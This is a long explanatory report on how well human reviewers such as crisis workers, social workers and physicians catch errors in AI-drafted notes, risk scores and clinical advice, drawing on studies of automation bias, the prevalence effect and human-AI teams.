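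People who apply a protocol also need permission to depart from it. WashU's *As 988 transformed crisis care, counselors balanced new rules with professional judgment* (2026) describes interviews with 28 crisis-line workers in Missouri, who sometimes stayed on calls longer than recommended or adapted safety plans to the caller. The interviews show why experienced staff do this, but not whether the callers did better as a result.

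One reviewer is enough for small corrections and for emergencies, where a colleague's opinion would take too long. A second opinion is most useful when a mistake would be serious and there is time to think. The invented reviewers in the earlier example each recognise 80% of real cases and dismiss 95% of harmless ones. If two of them read every case independently and either can escalate it, they miss 4% of real cases instead of 20%, but raise false alarms in nearly 10% of harmless cases instead of 5%. If both have to agree before anyone acts, they miss 36% of real cases.

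Two reviewers with the same outlook will tend to overlook the same things, so the real gain from a second reviewer would be smaller. A psychiatrist like A would learn more from a colleague like B or C than from another A. Jafari and colleagues recommend treating disagreement between experts as a reason for more cautious AI behaviour or closer human review, which is much better than averaging ratings of "safe" and "dangerous" into "probably fine".

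None of these studies compared psychiatrists, psychologists and crisis workers on the same replies, so their training is the best guide to who should review what. Psychiatrists, as physicians, should review replies about medication, withdrawal, psychosis and mania. Psychologists are well placed to judge whether months of chatbot advice are helping someone face her fears or avoid them. They may also be good at settling disagreements between reviewers. Each conversation in Bentley's study was rated by one psychologist and two counsellors or therapists. When the raters split two to one, the psychologist was in the minority in only 7 of 113 cases, compared with about 38 expected by chance, although only two psychologists took part.

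A user who may be in danger tonight needs a trained crisis worker who can talk to her, help her get away from anything she might use to harm herself, and stay on the line, as counsellors and coaches do in the better youth services. The crisis worker should not have to wait for a reviewer to predict what the user will do, because clinicians predict suicide very poorly. If she discloses a plan, the protocol should have somebody contact her even when the reviewer thinks she is unlikely to act on it.

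## Can social workers and their managers keep AI errors out of case records and decisions?

A social worker who checks an AI's note of a home visit has an advantage over a psychiatrist who reviews a stranger's chat, because she was at the visit. Many British councils rely on that advantage. Their social workers record visits and meetings, an AI writes them up, and the workers correct the text before it goes on file. Some American child protection agencies use software that scores reports of abuse or neglect by risk, and the person who reviews a score has usually never met the family.

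### An invented mention of suicide

The main evidence on AI notes is *Scribe and Prejudice*, which the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, published in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed 39 people in 2025, mostly social workers who used the tools, and the study covered 17 councils in England and Scotland. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, described the results in a webinar, CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

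The tools turn a recorded conversation into a transcript, a summary and often a list of actions. One of them, Magic Notes, was in use in 85 councils in 2025. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026) reports that social workers spend only about a fifth of their week face to face with the people they support, which helps explain the tools' appeal. Some interviewees had halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved two or three minutes here and there.

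One worker deleted a claim in an AI-generated note that a client had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, which the client had never mentioned. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes other interviewees who saw wrong names on a child's file, or a passage about somebody's cat. Bruff also mentioned notes that focused on pets or the weather when the important matter was intense arguments between a child's parents. One worker called the AI's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time rewriting it.

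Some of these inventions come from the way the tools work. Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE explains in *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (Hilborne, 2026) that the language model fills gaps where the sound is poor or there is a long silence, which makes the text read better but also makes fabrications more likely. Poor sound and long silences are presumably common on home visits to distressed families.

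A small transcription error can also reverse the meaning of a record. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* describes a medical tool that turned "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage, into a record that the patient had it. A similar error in a child's file could drop the "never" from "he's never hit me".

The Local Government Association's *Kingston Council* reports that the London council found Magic Notes' transcripts to be more than 96% accurate. If that figure counts words, the transcript of an hour's conversation of about 9,000 words could still contain up to 360 wrong ones, though most would be harmless. The figure covers only transcripts, and summaries can add more mistakes.

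### Two minutes or line by line

Councils and suppliers agree that the social worker is responsible for the note, and that nothing goes on file until she signs it off, but they disagree about what a proper check involves. Some of the workers Bruff's team interviewed went through each document line by line and saved no time. Others spent two minutes skimming for glaring errors, then pasted the document into the council's system.

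None of the interviewees thought that AI errors remained in their own records, but some had seen possible ones in their colleagues' work. Careful workers may have been more likely to volunteer for an interview. Some interviewees may also have been wrong about their own records, since they wouldn't know about errors they had missed.

Checking records thoroughly rather than quickly takes up much of the time the tools are supposed to save. Suppose a worker records ten conversations a week. She spends 20 minutes on checking if each takes two minutes, and five hours if each takes half an hour. The difference of 4 hours 40 minutes is about half of the time saved in a pilot in Dumfries and Galloway, in south-west Scotland, where staff saved up to nine hours a week.

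Many managers judge the tools mainly by time saved. One manager wanted to test whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. A worker told the researchers that her team talked more often about how much time the tool had saved than about quality. Parker argues that councils should protect some of the saved time for checking. Otherwise, the second home visit takes up the time the worker would have spent checking the note from the first.

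Dumfries and Galloway has avoided some of this pressure. Stephen Morgan, who runs its social work services, told the webinar that the council doesn't use the tool to raise caseloads and that staff must edit every note. Requiring edits is sensible, but in the simulation with AI-drafted replies to patients, physicians edited faulty drafts and still left the errors in.

*What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,127 carers in England. Each read a scenario about a care assessment in which the social worker took notes by hand, used an AI tool and checked the summary, or used the tool with no mention of a check. Fairness ratings were lower on nearly every measure when the scenario mentioned no check. With a check, the AI version scored higher than handwritten notes on transparency, but lower on privacy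 and on treating the person as more than a case. The scenario didn't say how thorough the check was, so it could have been a two-minute skim.

### Memory as a check

Only someone who attended the meeting can tell that an AI-written note includes a statement nobody made, or leaves out the most important thing a mother said. A manager who reads a fluent sentence about suicidal thoughts has no reason to doubt it and would be right to act on it. The social worker who attended is therefore the best person to check the note.

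A social worker becomes less able to catch errors in an AI's note as her memory of the visit fades. By Friday she may not remember which of the five mothers she saw that week said she wasn't sleeping. When she reads the note, she may also fill gaps in her memory with what the AI wrote, so that an invented detail starts to feel familiar. The study didn't measure how quickly this happens, but requiring workers to check each note on the day of the visit would take little extra effort.

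Many social workers like AI note-taking tools because they can look at the family instead of a notepad. But a worker who writes nothing down has only her memory to check the AI's account against. Two or three handwritten lines on the most important points, such as injuries, threats, any mention of self-harm and who was present, would give her a separate record without disrupting the conversation.

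Some workers don't record families and instead dictate their own account to the tool afterwards. The AI can still garble the account, but the worker has already decided what was important. Dictation also suits people who find a recording device distressing, such as children with bad memories of police interviews.

The parent or child was also at the visit, so a council could show them the note within a few days and ask them to point out any errors. That won't work for every visit, because a note that contains a child's disclosure about her father must not go to him.

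### When the recording is gone

The recording would settle most disputes, but some tools delete it within 30 days by default. Lefley gives the example of a care case, in which a family court decides whether a child is at enough risk for the state to intervene. If the social worker states in evidence that a mother talked about suicide and the mother denies it, the court can't listen to the conversation. Lefley also warns that parents who know no recording exists could falsely claim that an accurate record is wrong, which she calls the liar's dividend.

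Police and prosecutors in England and Wales already stress the importance of keeping the original audio when they use AI to transcribe it. The choice is harder for social work because storing years of recordings from families' homes would be expensive and would put their privacy at risk. JUSTICE accepts that any standard has to take account of storage and data protection. Councils could keep the audio only for cases that may go to court, but they may not know on day 30 which cases those are. Keeping recordings longer for any family with an open child protection inquiry would probably cover most of those cases.

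### A score from 1 to 20

Scores enter earlier, when somebody phones a child protection hotline. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how the first version worked.

A call worker listens to the report and decides whether to "screen in" the family, meaning a social worker will investigate. For each child, the tool used two statistical models trained on reports from 2010 to 2014. One estimated the chance that the authorities would later place the child outside the home, and the other estimated the chance of another report. The models used the county's records of earlier child welfare cases, welfare benefits, criminal justice and behavioural health. The tool turned each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the worker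 the highest score of any child in the family.

The worker could decide against the score, but if any child scored 18 or more for placement outside the home, the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation. Workers and supervisors still closed about a third of these reports, which the tool labelled "mandatory screen-ins". The score played no part in some decisions because the law required an investigation anyway, for example after a report of sexual abuse.

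### What workers did with wrong scores

For part of the tool's first 17 months, a fault made some database queries return zero, so the tool scored some families as if parts of their history didn't exist. Researchers could hardly show child protection workers false scores on purpose, so the fault gave De-Arteaga and colleagues a rare chance to study how workers respond to them. They recalculated what the scores should have been and compared them with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports.

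Workers paid attention to the tool. Before its launch they screened in 58% of the reports that would have received the mandatory label, and afterwards they screened in 71%. The overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigates as many families as it has staff for.

The workers didn't follow the scores blindly, though. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but about 30% of the rest. Even when the placement score on the screen was more than 12 points too low, they screened in high-risk families as often as when the mandatory label appeared. Among the families in the 11 to 15 group whom investigators visited, more than half of the underscored ones later had a case opened, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had good reasons to screen them in.

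Workers were worse at resisting scores that were too high. They screened in for investigation 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those the fault had wrongly labelled. Some of these errors may have been small, such as an 18 that should have been a 17. The procedure also pushed workers towards investigating, because they needed a supervisor's approval to close these reports but not to investigate them.

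De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why workers coped so well. They still had the caller's account and the original records, which showed the missing history. The tool gave them only a number, with no explanation that might have discouraged them from checking. The staff in 2016 had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed. Workers hired since then may never have done the job without a score.

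The study may make the workers look slightly better than they were. The recalculated scores used later information, such as who the alleged abuser was. If an investigation produced that information, a family's recalculated score could have risen because the worker had screened the family in. The researchers think such changes mattered less than the fault itself.

### Black and white families

Critics worry that these tools pass on the racial bias in the records they learn from. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the decisions of Allegheny's workers with those the tool would have made alone, if the county had investigated every child the tool rated high risk. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022)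 repeated the comparison after the county supplied better data. The table gives the corrected figures for reports in which workers had a choice.

| Share of children screened in | Black children | White children | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

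The tool alone would have more than doubled the gap between Black and white children's investigation rates. Part of that increase comes from the tool investigating more families of both races, but Black children would still have been 36% more likely than white children to face an investigation, compared with 16% under the workers. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) describes a worker who discounted old records because, in the worker's view, a decade-old prison sentence had no bearing on the family's present situation.

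The corrected data reversed another result. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children and the workers for 46.5%. With the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% and 50.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded they could no longer say which was more accurate. The measure also favours the tool, because it counts a decision as right if it matches what the tool is built to predict, while a call worker may be judging whether the child is in danger this week.

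The table compares workers with an imaginary system in which nobody could override the score. It doesn't show whether the tool helped the workers, and the gap was about the same before the tool's launch as after. Rittenhouse (2026) found that introducing the tool reduced racial disparities in both screening and removals from home. A field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), found that giving workers a score reduced unwarranted disparities among low-risk children. A low score may have led workers to see a Black child's situation as they would any other low-risk child's. These results are compatible with those of Stapleton and colleagues, because a score can correct a worker's bias in some cases and add its own in others.

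Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, responded less to risk scores than Allegheny's did. Wildeman and three co-authors (2026) analysed transcripts of their discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* The workers ignored scores in the middle of the range and noticed very high or low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said that it relied too much on history or lacked context, and they rarely changed their decision. They may have been right each time, but workers can say that a score lacks context whenever they disagree with it, even when the score is right.

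### Ten years later

Allegheny has kept its tool and introduced a second version in December 2018. Project Milk Carton's *The Number that Knocks* (2026), a critical series by an advocacy newsletter, describes agencies that dropped theirs. Software in Illinois rated more than 4,100 children as having at least a 90% chance of death or serious injury, but didn't rate as high risk some children whose deaths made the news. The state ended the programme in December 2017. A pilot in Los Angeles that finished in 2014 correctly identified 171 of the highest-risk cases and raised 3,829 false alarms, so about 4% of its alarms were correct. The county abandoned that system, but in late 2024 it permanently adopted a different one, which it said had improved children's safety.

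Oregon dropped its tool in 2022, weeks after an Associated Press investigation into racial disparities in Allegheny's. New York City has expanded its use, from one predictive score in 2018 to six algorithms, according to Defector's *New York’s Use Of AI For Family Policing*. The city's child protection agency says the algorithms need no public oversight because they only choose which cases staff should review. But if the software ranks a child's case too low, the case may miss that extra review, and nobody would notice the error.

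More child welfare agencies may soon use predictive analytics. Project Milk Carton's newsletter *The Number That Knocks* (2026) reports that applications closed in July 2026 for a $6 million federal programme to pilot it, with up to ten grants of $400,000 to $600,000. The newsletter also reports that a federal inquiry into whether Allegheny's tool discriminates against disabled people had produced no public findings since 2022.

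### What a manager can check

Allegheny's original procedure required a supervisor's approval only when a worker closed a report that the tool had rated very high and labeled mandatory. It didn't require a supervisor to check when a worker investigated a family because of a false high score, or when a fault made a score too low to get the mandatory label. Supervisors would have a chance of finding both kinds of error if they reviewed a random sample of decisions, including low scores and families the worker chose to investigate.

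Managers who check AI notes weren't at the meeting, so they can't compare the notes with their own memory of it. In Dumfries and Galloway, first-line managers make sure that records are personal to the child and don't read as if an AI wrote them. This check probably improves the language, but it would miss a false sentence that is well written. It also removes signs of AI writing that might have made a later reader cautious. According to CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that gives advice on care law, the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends nearly the opposite, that AI-generated records be clearly identifiable.

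A better test is possible in case supervision, the regular meeting where a social worker and her manager discuss her cases. The manager could ask the worker to describe a recent visit before either of them opens the note, then compare her description with the note. If the note mentions suicidal thoughts and the worker didn't, either the AI made them up or she left out something serious. This works best within a few days of the visit.

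Sampling records can reveal patterns that an individual worker can't see. Parker points out that slight but persistent gender bias in summaries is harder to spot than a false statement. A single note that calls a mother "emotional" means little, but fifty notes that describe mothers as emotional and fathers as frustrated would be worth raising with the supplier.

To find invented statements, though, someone has to compare the finished note with the recording. Suppose a manager does this for two one-hour visits a week, with the families' consent. It would take her more than two hours a week, and after ten weeks she would have checked 20 notes. Even if she found no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 15%, by the rule of three. If 15 managers pooled their results and found no serious errors in 300 notes, that limit would fall to about 1%. A council can spare the staff time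 for this once or twice a year, but it must choose its sample before the supplier deletes the audio.

### Rules that differ from one council to the next

Social workers get little consistent guidance on using AI and checking its output. Some councils ban AI transcription in assessments required by law, decisions about a person's mental capacity, or safeguarding work. Others allow it if the person consents and the worker reviews the result. Some police forces forbid it in joint meetings about a child. Scottish social workers must keep accurate records under their regulator's code, whatever tool they use, but that duty doesn't specify how long they should spend checking them.

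Social Work England, the regulator, says in *The emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* that it has so far commissioned research, including a review of 119 articles on AI in social work and related fields. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants regulators and councils to agree on when social workers may use AI tools in formal proceedings and who else shares responsibility for errors. Its researchers found that individual social workers are currently solely responsible for errors, although they didn't choose the software and can't test it.

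A ban limited to statutory work would protect the most consequential documents, but errors could still reach them indirectly. A child may first mention being hit during a routine chat about school, and the note of that chat goes into the file that a social worker later uses to write her court statement. The content of a conversation is therefore a better guide to which notes need checking than its official category. If anyone mentions abuse, self-harm or a threat, the worker could check that passage of the note against the recording the same day, which would take a few minutes.

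No published evaluation from 2026 appears to have measured how many AI errors remain in case records after social workers have checked them. Bruff said that councils mostly evaluate efficiency, and that many that wanted to do more lacked the money. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns* describes an earlier evaluation, paid for by the supplier of Magic Notes, that relied on what practitioners noticed. They reported saving time but also had to correct inaccuracies and assumptions.

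Any such evaluation should also test notes that social workers write without AI. Parker suggests that responsible use of the tools may produce records as good as, or better than, those an overstretched social worker writes alone. Workers who write up a visit from memory days later also leave things out, and no one has counted those errors either. Researchers could record visits, have some workers write their own notes and others correct an AI draft for the same visits, and compare both sets with the audio.

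## Why do reviewers approve wrong answers, and what helps?

A social worker can't report an error she didn't notice in an AI-written note, so researchers plant errors and count how many each reviewer catches. These experiments show fairly clearly that people approve wrong answers. They are less clear about why, and there is even less evidence on what helps.

### When errors are rare

If a reviewer reads 40 AI drafts a day and one in ten is faulty, she sees four errors a day and soon learns what they look like. If one in 200 is faulty, she sees one a week. The table shows what follows if 80% of faulty drafts and 5% of sound ones seem odd to her, and each odd draft takes her ten minutes to look into. All these figures are invented.

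| Out of 1,000 drafts | One in ten is faulty | One in 200 is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts | 100 | 5 |
| Faulty drafts that strike her as odd | 80 | 4 |
| Sound drafts that strike her as odd | 45 | 50 |
| Odd drafts that are really faulty | 64% | 7% |
| Checking time per error found | 16 minutes | 2 hours 14 minutes |

She is equally able to tell good drafts from bad ones in both columns. But when errors are rare, more than nine in ten of her suspicions are false alarms, so a sensible, busy reviewer starts approving odd-looking drafts. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

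Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, measured the effect in a working hospital. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of the mammograms showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in one sitting, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those cancers were visible to someone who expected them. The two readings differed in other ways, but the radiologists presumably tried at least as hard in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

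The prevalence effect may be weaker or stronger when people read drafts than when they search images. The closest evidence comes from programmers. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised an AI coding agent through six tasks. In some tasks the agent's code was wrong but passed the visible checks, and in others it openly failed them. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after an open failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The groups were small and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for difficulty. If the same is true of clinicians, a physician who catches a bad draft may be more careful for only the next message or two.

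### Fluent text and the pull of a draft

A chatbot states a wrong dose as confidently as a right one. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls this the "fluency trap". The worry is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no study that directly tested whether fluency makes people accept more errors. Indirect evidence suggests that people feel sure of work that looks finished. In the coding experiment, participants who had left a hidden defect in place rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 cases. Asking reviewers whether they are sure would therefore identify few bad approvals.

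Omissions are especially hard to notice, like the missing question about pregnancy in the reply to the woman with nausea. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases that resembled real questions from general physicians to specialists. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to mention a necessary test.

A draft also pulls the reader's judgement towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI's estimates beside the images. Their accuracy improved overall, but in about 7% of cases an expert dropped a correct judgement in favour of a wrong AI estimate. The AI's number carried almost as much weight in the final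 answer as the expert's own earlier estimate. Giving good advice about half the weight is reasonable, but it becomes a problem when people can't tell good advice from bad and give both the same weight.

The effect can be much larger. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggested categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy dropped less, from 82.3% to 45.5%. The product was fictional, and radiologists in a real clinic might soon stop trusting software that was wrong so often.

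Evidence from real consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared physicians' notes from consultations with and without a chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, so the physicians weren't copying the AI's assessments in any detectable way. The comparison can't show whether they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

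### Short time and the cost of disagreeing

Rosbach and colleagues also put half of the images under a time limit. When hurried, the experts relied more on the AI and made larger mistakes, but they did not abandon correct judgements more often. In the coding experiment, participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. But when they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of the task not typing (62% against 43%), probably because they were reading and thinking, which a reviewer with a queue has little time to do.

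Disagreeing with the AI can also take more effort and carry more risk than approving its answer. A reviewer can approve a draft with one click, but if she overrides it, she may have to write a reason, find a supervisor (as in Allegheny County), and take the blame if the AI turns out to be right. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol of a trial with physicians in Pakistan, lists diffusion of responsibility among the suspected causes of automation bias. A physician may feel less responsible for an answer if she sees the responsibility as partly the software's.

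None of these experiments compared people who were penalised for overriding the AI with people who were not, so the size of this effect is unknown. Social pressure can also push people away from AI. In the workplace experiment *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers gained less from AI recommendations when others could see how much they relied on them. The AI alone was right 85% of the time. Of the workers who would have beaten that figure with its help, one in four failed to when their reliance was visible. Embarrassing clinic staff for using AI could therefore lead them to reject good advice, just as penalising overrides could lead them to accept bad advice.

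### Does training protect physicians?

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial in Pakistan, ran from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had finished a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients. They could use ordinary resources and, if they wished, recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of physicians consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

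| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These averages understate the harm on the faulty cases. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with sound advice, the loss in reasoning score on the other three would be twice the average, or roughly 23 to 28 points.

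The course didn't make the physicians safe from faulty AI advice. It may still have helped, but the trial can't show this because every participant had taken it. The trial also can't show whether faulty advice is worse than none, because no group worked without AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy well below what they achieved unaided.

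Knowing the subject may protect people from approving wrong answers more than familiarity with AI does. In the coding experiment, participants who often used AI agents caught no more hidden defects than others. Beginners in the programming language caught 17% of the defects, while advanced programmers caught 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the radiologists showed the same pattern.

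### When a person and an AI do worse together

Most advice from a good system is right, so it also matters whether a person and an AI working together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two partners alone, by 0.23 in Hedges' g, which measures a difference in units of the typical spread of scores. Combining them produced gains where people alone were better than the AI, and losses where the AI alone was better.

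This pattern makes sense if the person has the final word, as a reviewer does. Someone good at a task can often tell which suggestions to take, but someone worse at it than the AI will reject some right answers and accept some wrong ones.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis with newer experiments on generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers from 420 papers. Teams of people and AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations but fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.35. A random team result would therefore beat one from an unaided person about 65% of the time, and one from the better partner about 40% of the time.

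The comparison with the better partner is a harsh test. Researchers identify that partner only from the results, so luck slightly inflates its score. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI working alone, and the experiments differed greatly. The researchers checked only samples of 30 papers at each stage of their automated process. Still, two almost entirely separate sets of experiments gave the same result, which makes it hard to dismiss.

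*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises a meta-analysis of 52 clinical studies in which human-AI teams outperformed both the human alone and the AI alone less often than expected. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about treatment and care than those without it, but they took longer and did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone.

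### The argument that physicians will make AI care worse

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal JAMA in August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue that AI already rivals or outperforms physicians at taking a history, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing according to guidelines and managing chronic diseases. They add that once AI is consistently better, a physician who corrects it "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

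Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) gives two reasons why physicians could drag down AI. First, people distrust advice from algorithms even after learning that it is more accurate. About three quarters of studies on the subject found this tendency, which is strongest in experts. Second, physicians who rely on AI lose skill, as happened to endoscopists who used it in colonoscopies. The essay predicts that AI will be ready to work alone in some clinical tasks by 2030.

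Simple arithmetic supports much of the argument. A reviewer improves results only if she corrects more answers than she spoils. If the AI is right with probability *a*, and she corrects a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoils a share *s* of its right ones, she helps when

(1 − *a*) × *c* > *a* × *s*

Suppose a reviewer corrects 40% of the wrong answers. If the AI is right 80% of the time, she can wrongly change up to one in ten right answers without doing net harm. That limit falls to about one in 48 if the AI is right 95% of the time, and one in 250 if it is right 99% of the time. A better AI therefore leaves her less room for mistakes, and the prevalence effect suggests that she will also correct a smaller share of its errors.

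The formula counts every mistake equally. A reviewer who catches two missed heart attacks and orders ten needless blood tests has spoiled more answers than she corrected, but most patients would still want her there. The experiments behind the essay mostly measure average scores, which don't distinguish serious mistakes from minor ones.

The essay's evidence is also weaker than its conclusion. Epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) reports that the essay cites a trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 92% on diagnostic reasoning and physicians who used it scored 76%. But nearly all the data come from written cases and simulated tasks. The essay makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians. Two of its four authors have commercial interests, since Neal Khosla runs an AI clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in that company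 and in OpenAI. However, the cited studies used older models, so today's AI should do better on the same tests.

### Which replies stand up?

One argument for human review is that people and AI make different errors, so a reviewer can catch what the AI misses even if she is worse on average. Wu and colleagues found good evidence for this in a randomised study of 101 physicians. Each wrote management plans for six patients, two with GPT-5.4, two with any tools they liked and two with no AI. The physicians did better with AI but still scored below many AI systems working alone, partly because they left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had added all its suggestions to their own plans, they would have scored higher than either they or the AI did, so their strengths did differ, but the physicians mostly didn't make use of this. That result is a calculation based on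 a score that rewards completeness, so it may not carry over to a busy clinic.

People can sometimes achieve such gains. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people who answered a little over a third of quiz questions correctly on their own were right 81.7% of the time with AI help, whereas always using the best AI on the team would have given about 75%. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AIs' responses, so having two answers to compare may have helped more than being able to overrule one. It is unclear whether comparing answers would also help with questions about a child's symptoms.

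Review also improved texts that call for tact. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 health professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85.4% of scores for physician-revised AI drafts were 4 or higher, against 64.6% for physicians' own texts and 53.3% for AI texts alone. The AI alone did worse than the physicians, so the result fits the 2024 meta-analysis. It comes from scenarios at a single hospital.

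Another reply is that real cases can differ from those in the tests. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* points out that success at discrete tasks need not mean better care. It cites a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics in which AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but not the rate of treatment failure. Wu and colleagues also found that every model performed worse when they added details that should have made no difference. This reply rebuts the claim that AI care is already better for real patients. It doesn't show that a reviewer would correct the AI's answer in an unusual case, because she first has to recognise the case as unusual.

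A reviewer is most likely to recognise a wrong answer if she knows something the AI doesn't, as Allegheny's call workers did when faulty software left out parts of a family's history. This is the strongest argument for a human reviewer, and the evidence for it comes from real decisions. It doesn't apply to a physician who reads only the text the AI read.

Accountability is a reason to have a responsible person, but naming one doesn't make an answer more accurate. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that who would be liable for AI errors remains largely open. The same article quotes John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, who asks whether anyone with chest pain would want to be "treated by an LLM". The surveys on portal messages suggest that many patients would agree with him, and their wishes deserve weight whatever the accuracy figures.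 But some want a physician to check the draft because they assume she will catch its mistakes, and they should know how often physicians miss them.

### Judging first and testing reviewers

Reviewers can try to avoid anchoring by deciding before they see the AI's answer, but a randomised trial found no clear benefit over seeing it first. In that trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 points higher than clinicians without AI, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 6.8 points higher. The 3-point difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians who judged first and then saw the AI's advice corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong diagnoses, but gave up some right ones. The results of the meta-analysis of 52 clinical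 studies favoured considering the AI's output alongside one's own assessment over working in sequence.

So judging first is a weaker safeguard than it seems, and these studies didn't isolate its effect on faulty advice. It also takes nearly as long as doing the work without AI. Its clearest benefit is that a hospital can record the first judgement, then see how often the AI changed it and whether the change was an improvement. The quicker version for patient messages, in which the reviewer reads the message before opening the draft, has not been tested.

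Planted errors address the prevalence effect directly. In many countries, airport software already projects an image of a gun or explosive into a passenger's bag on the X-ray screen, and notifies the screener at once if she finds it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on 102 students who looked for a letter T among Ls. Only a tenth of the ordinary screens contained a T. Adding 50 screens that all contained a T, with feedback on them, helped the students find more of the Ts on the ordinary screens without noticeably more false alarms.

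The benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. A physician whom a clinic tests only with wrong doses might therefore look harder for wrong doses but still overlook a missing question. Other studies also found drawbacks to planting. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) tested 290 people who labelled images of blood cells. When half of the feedback images showed cancerous cells instead of a fifth, the labellers missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each mammogram.

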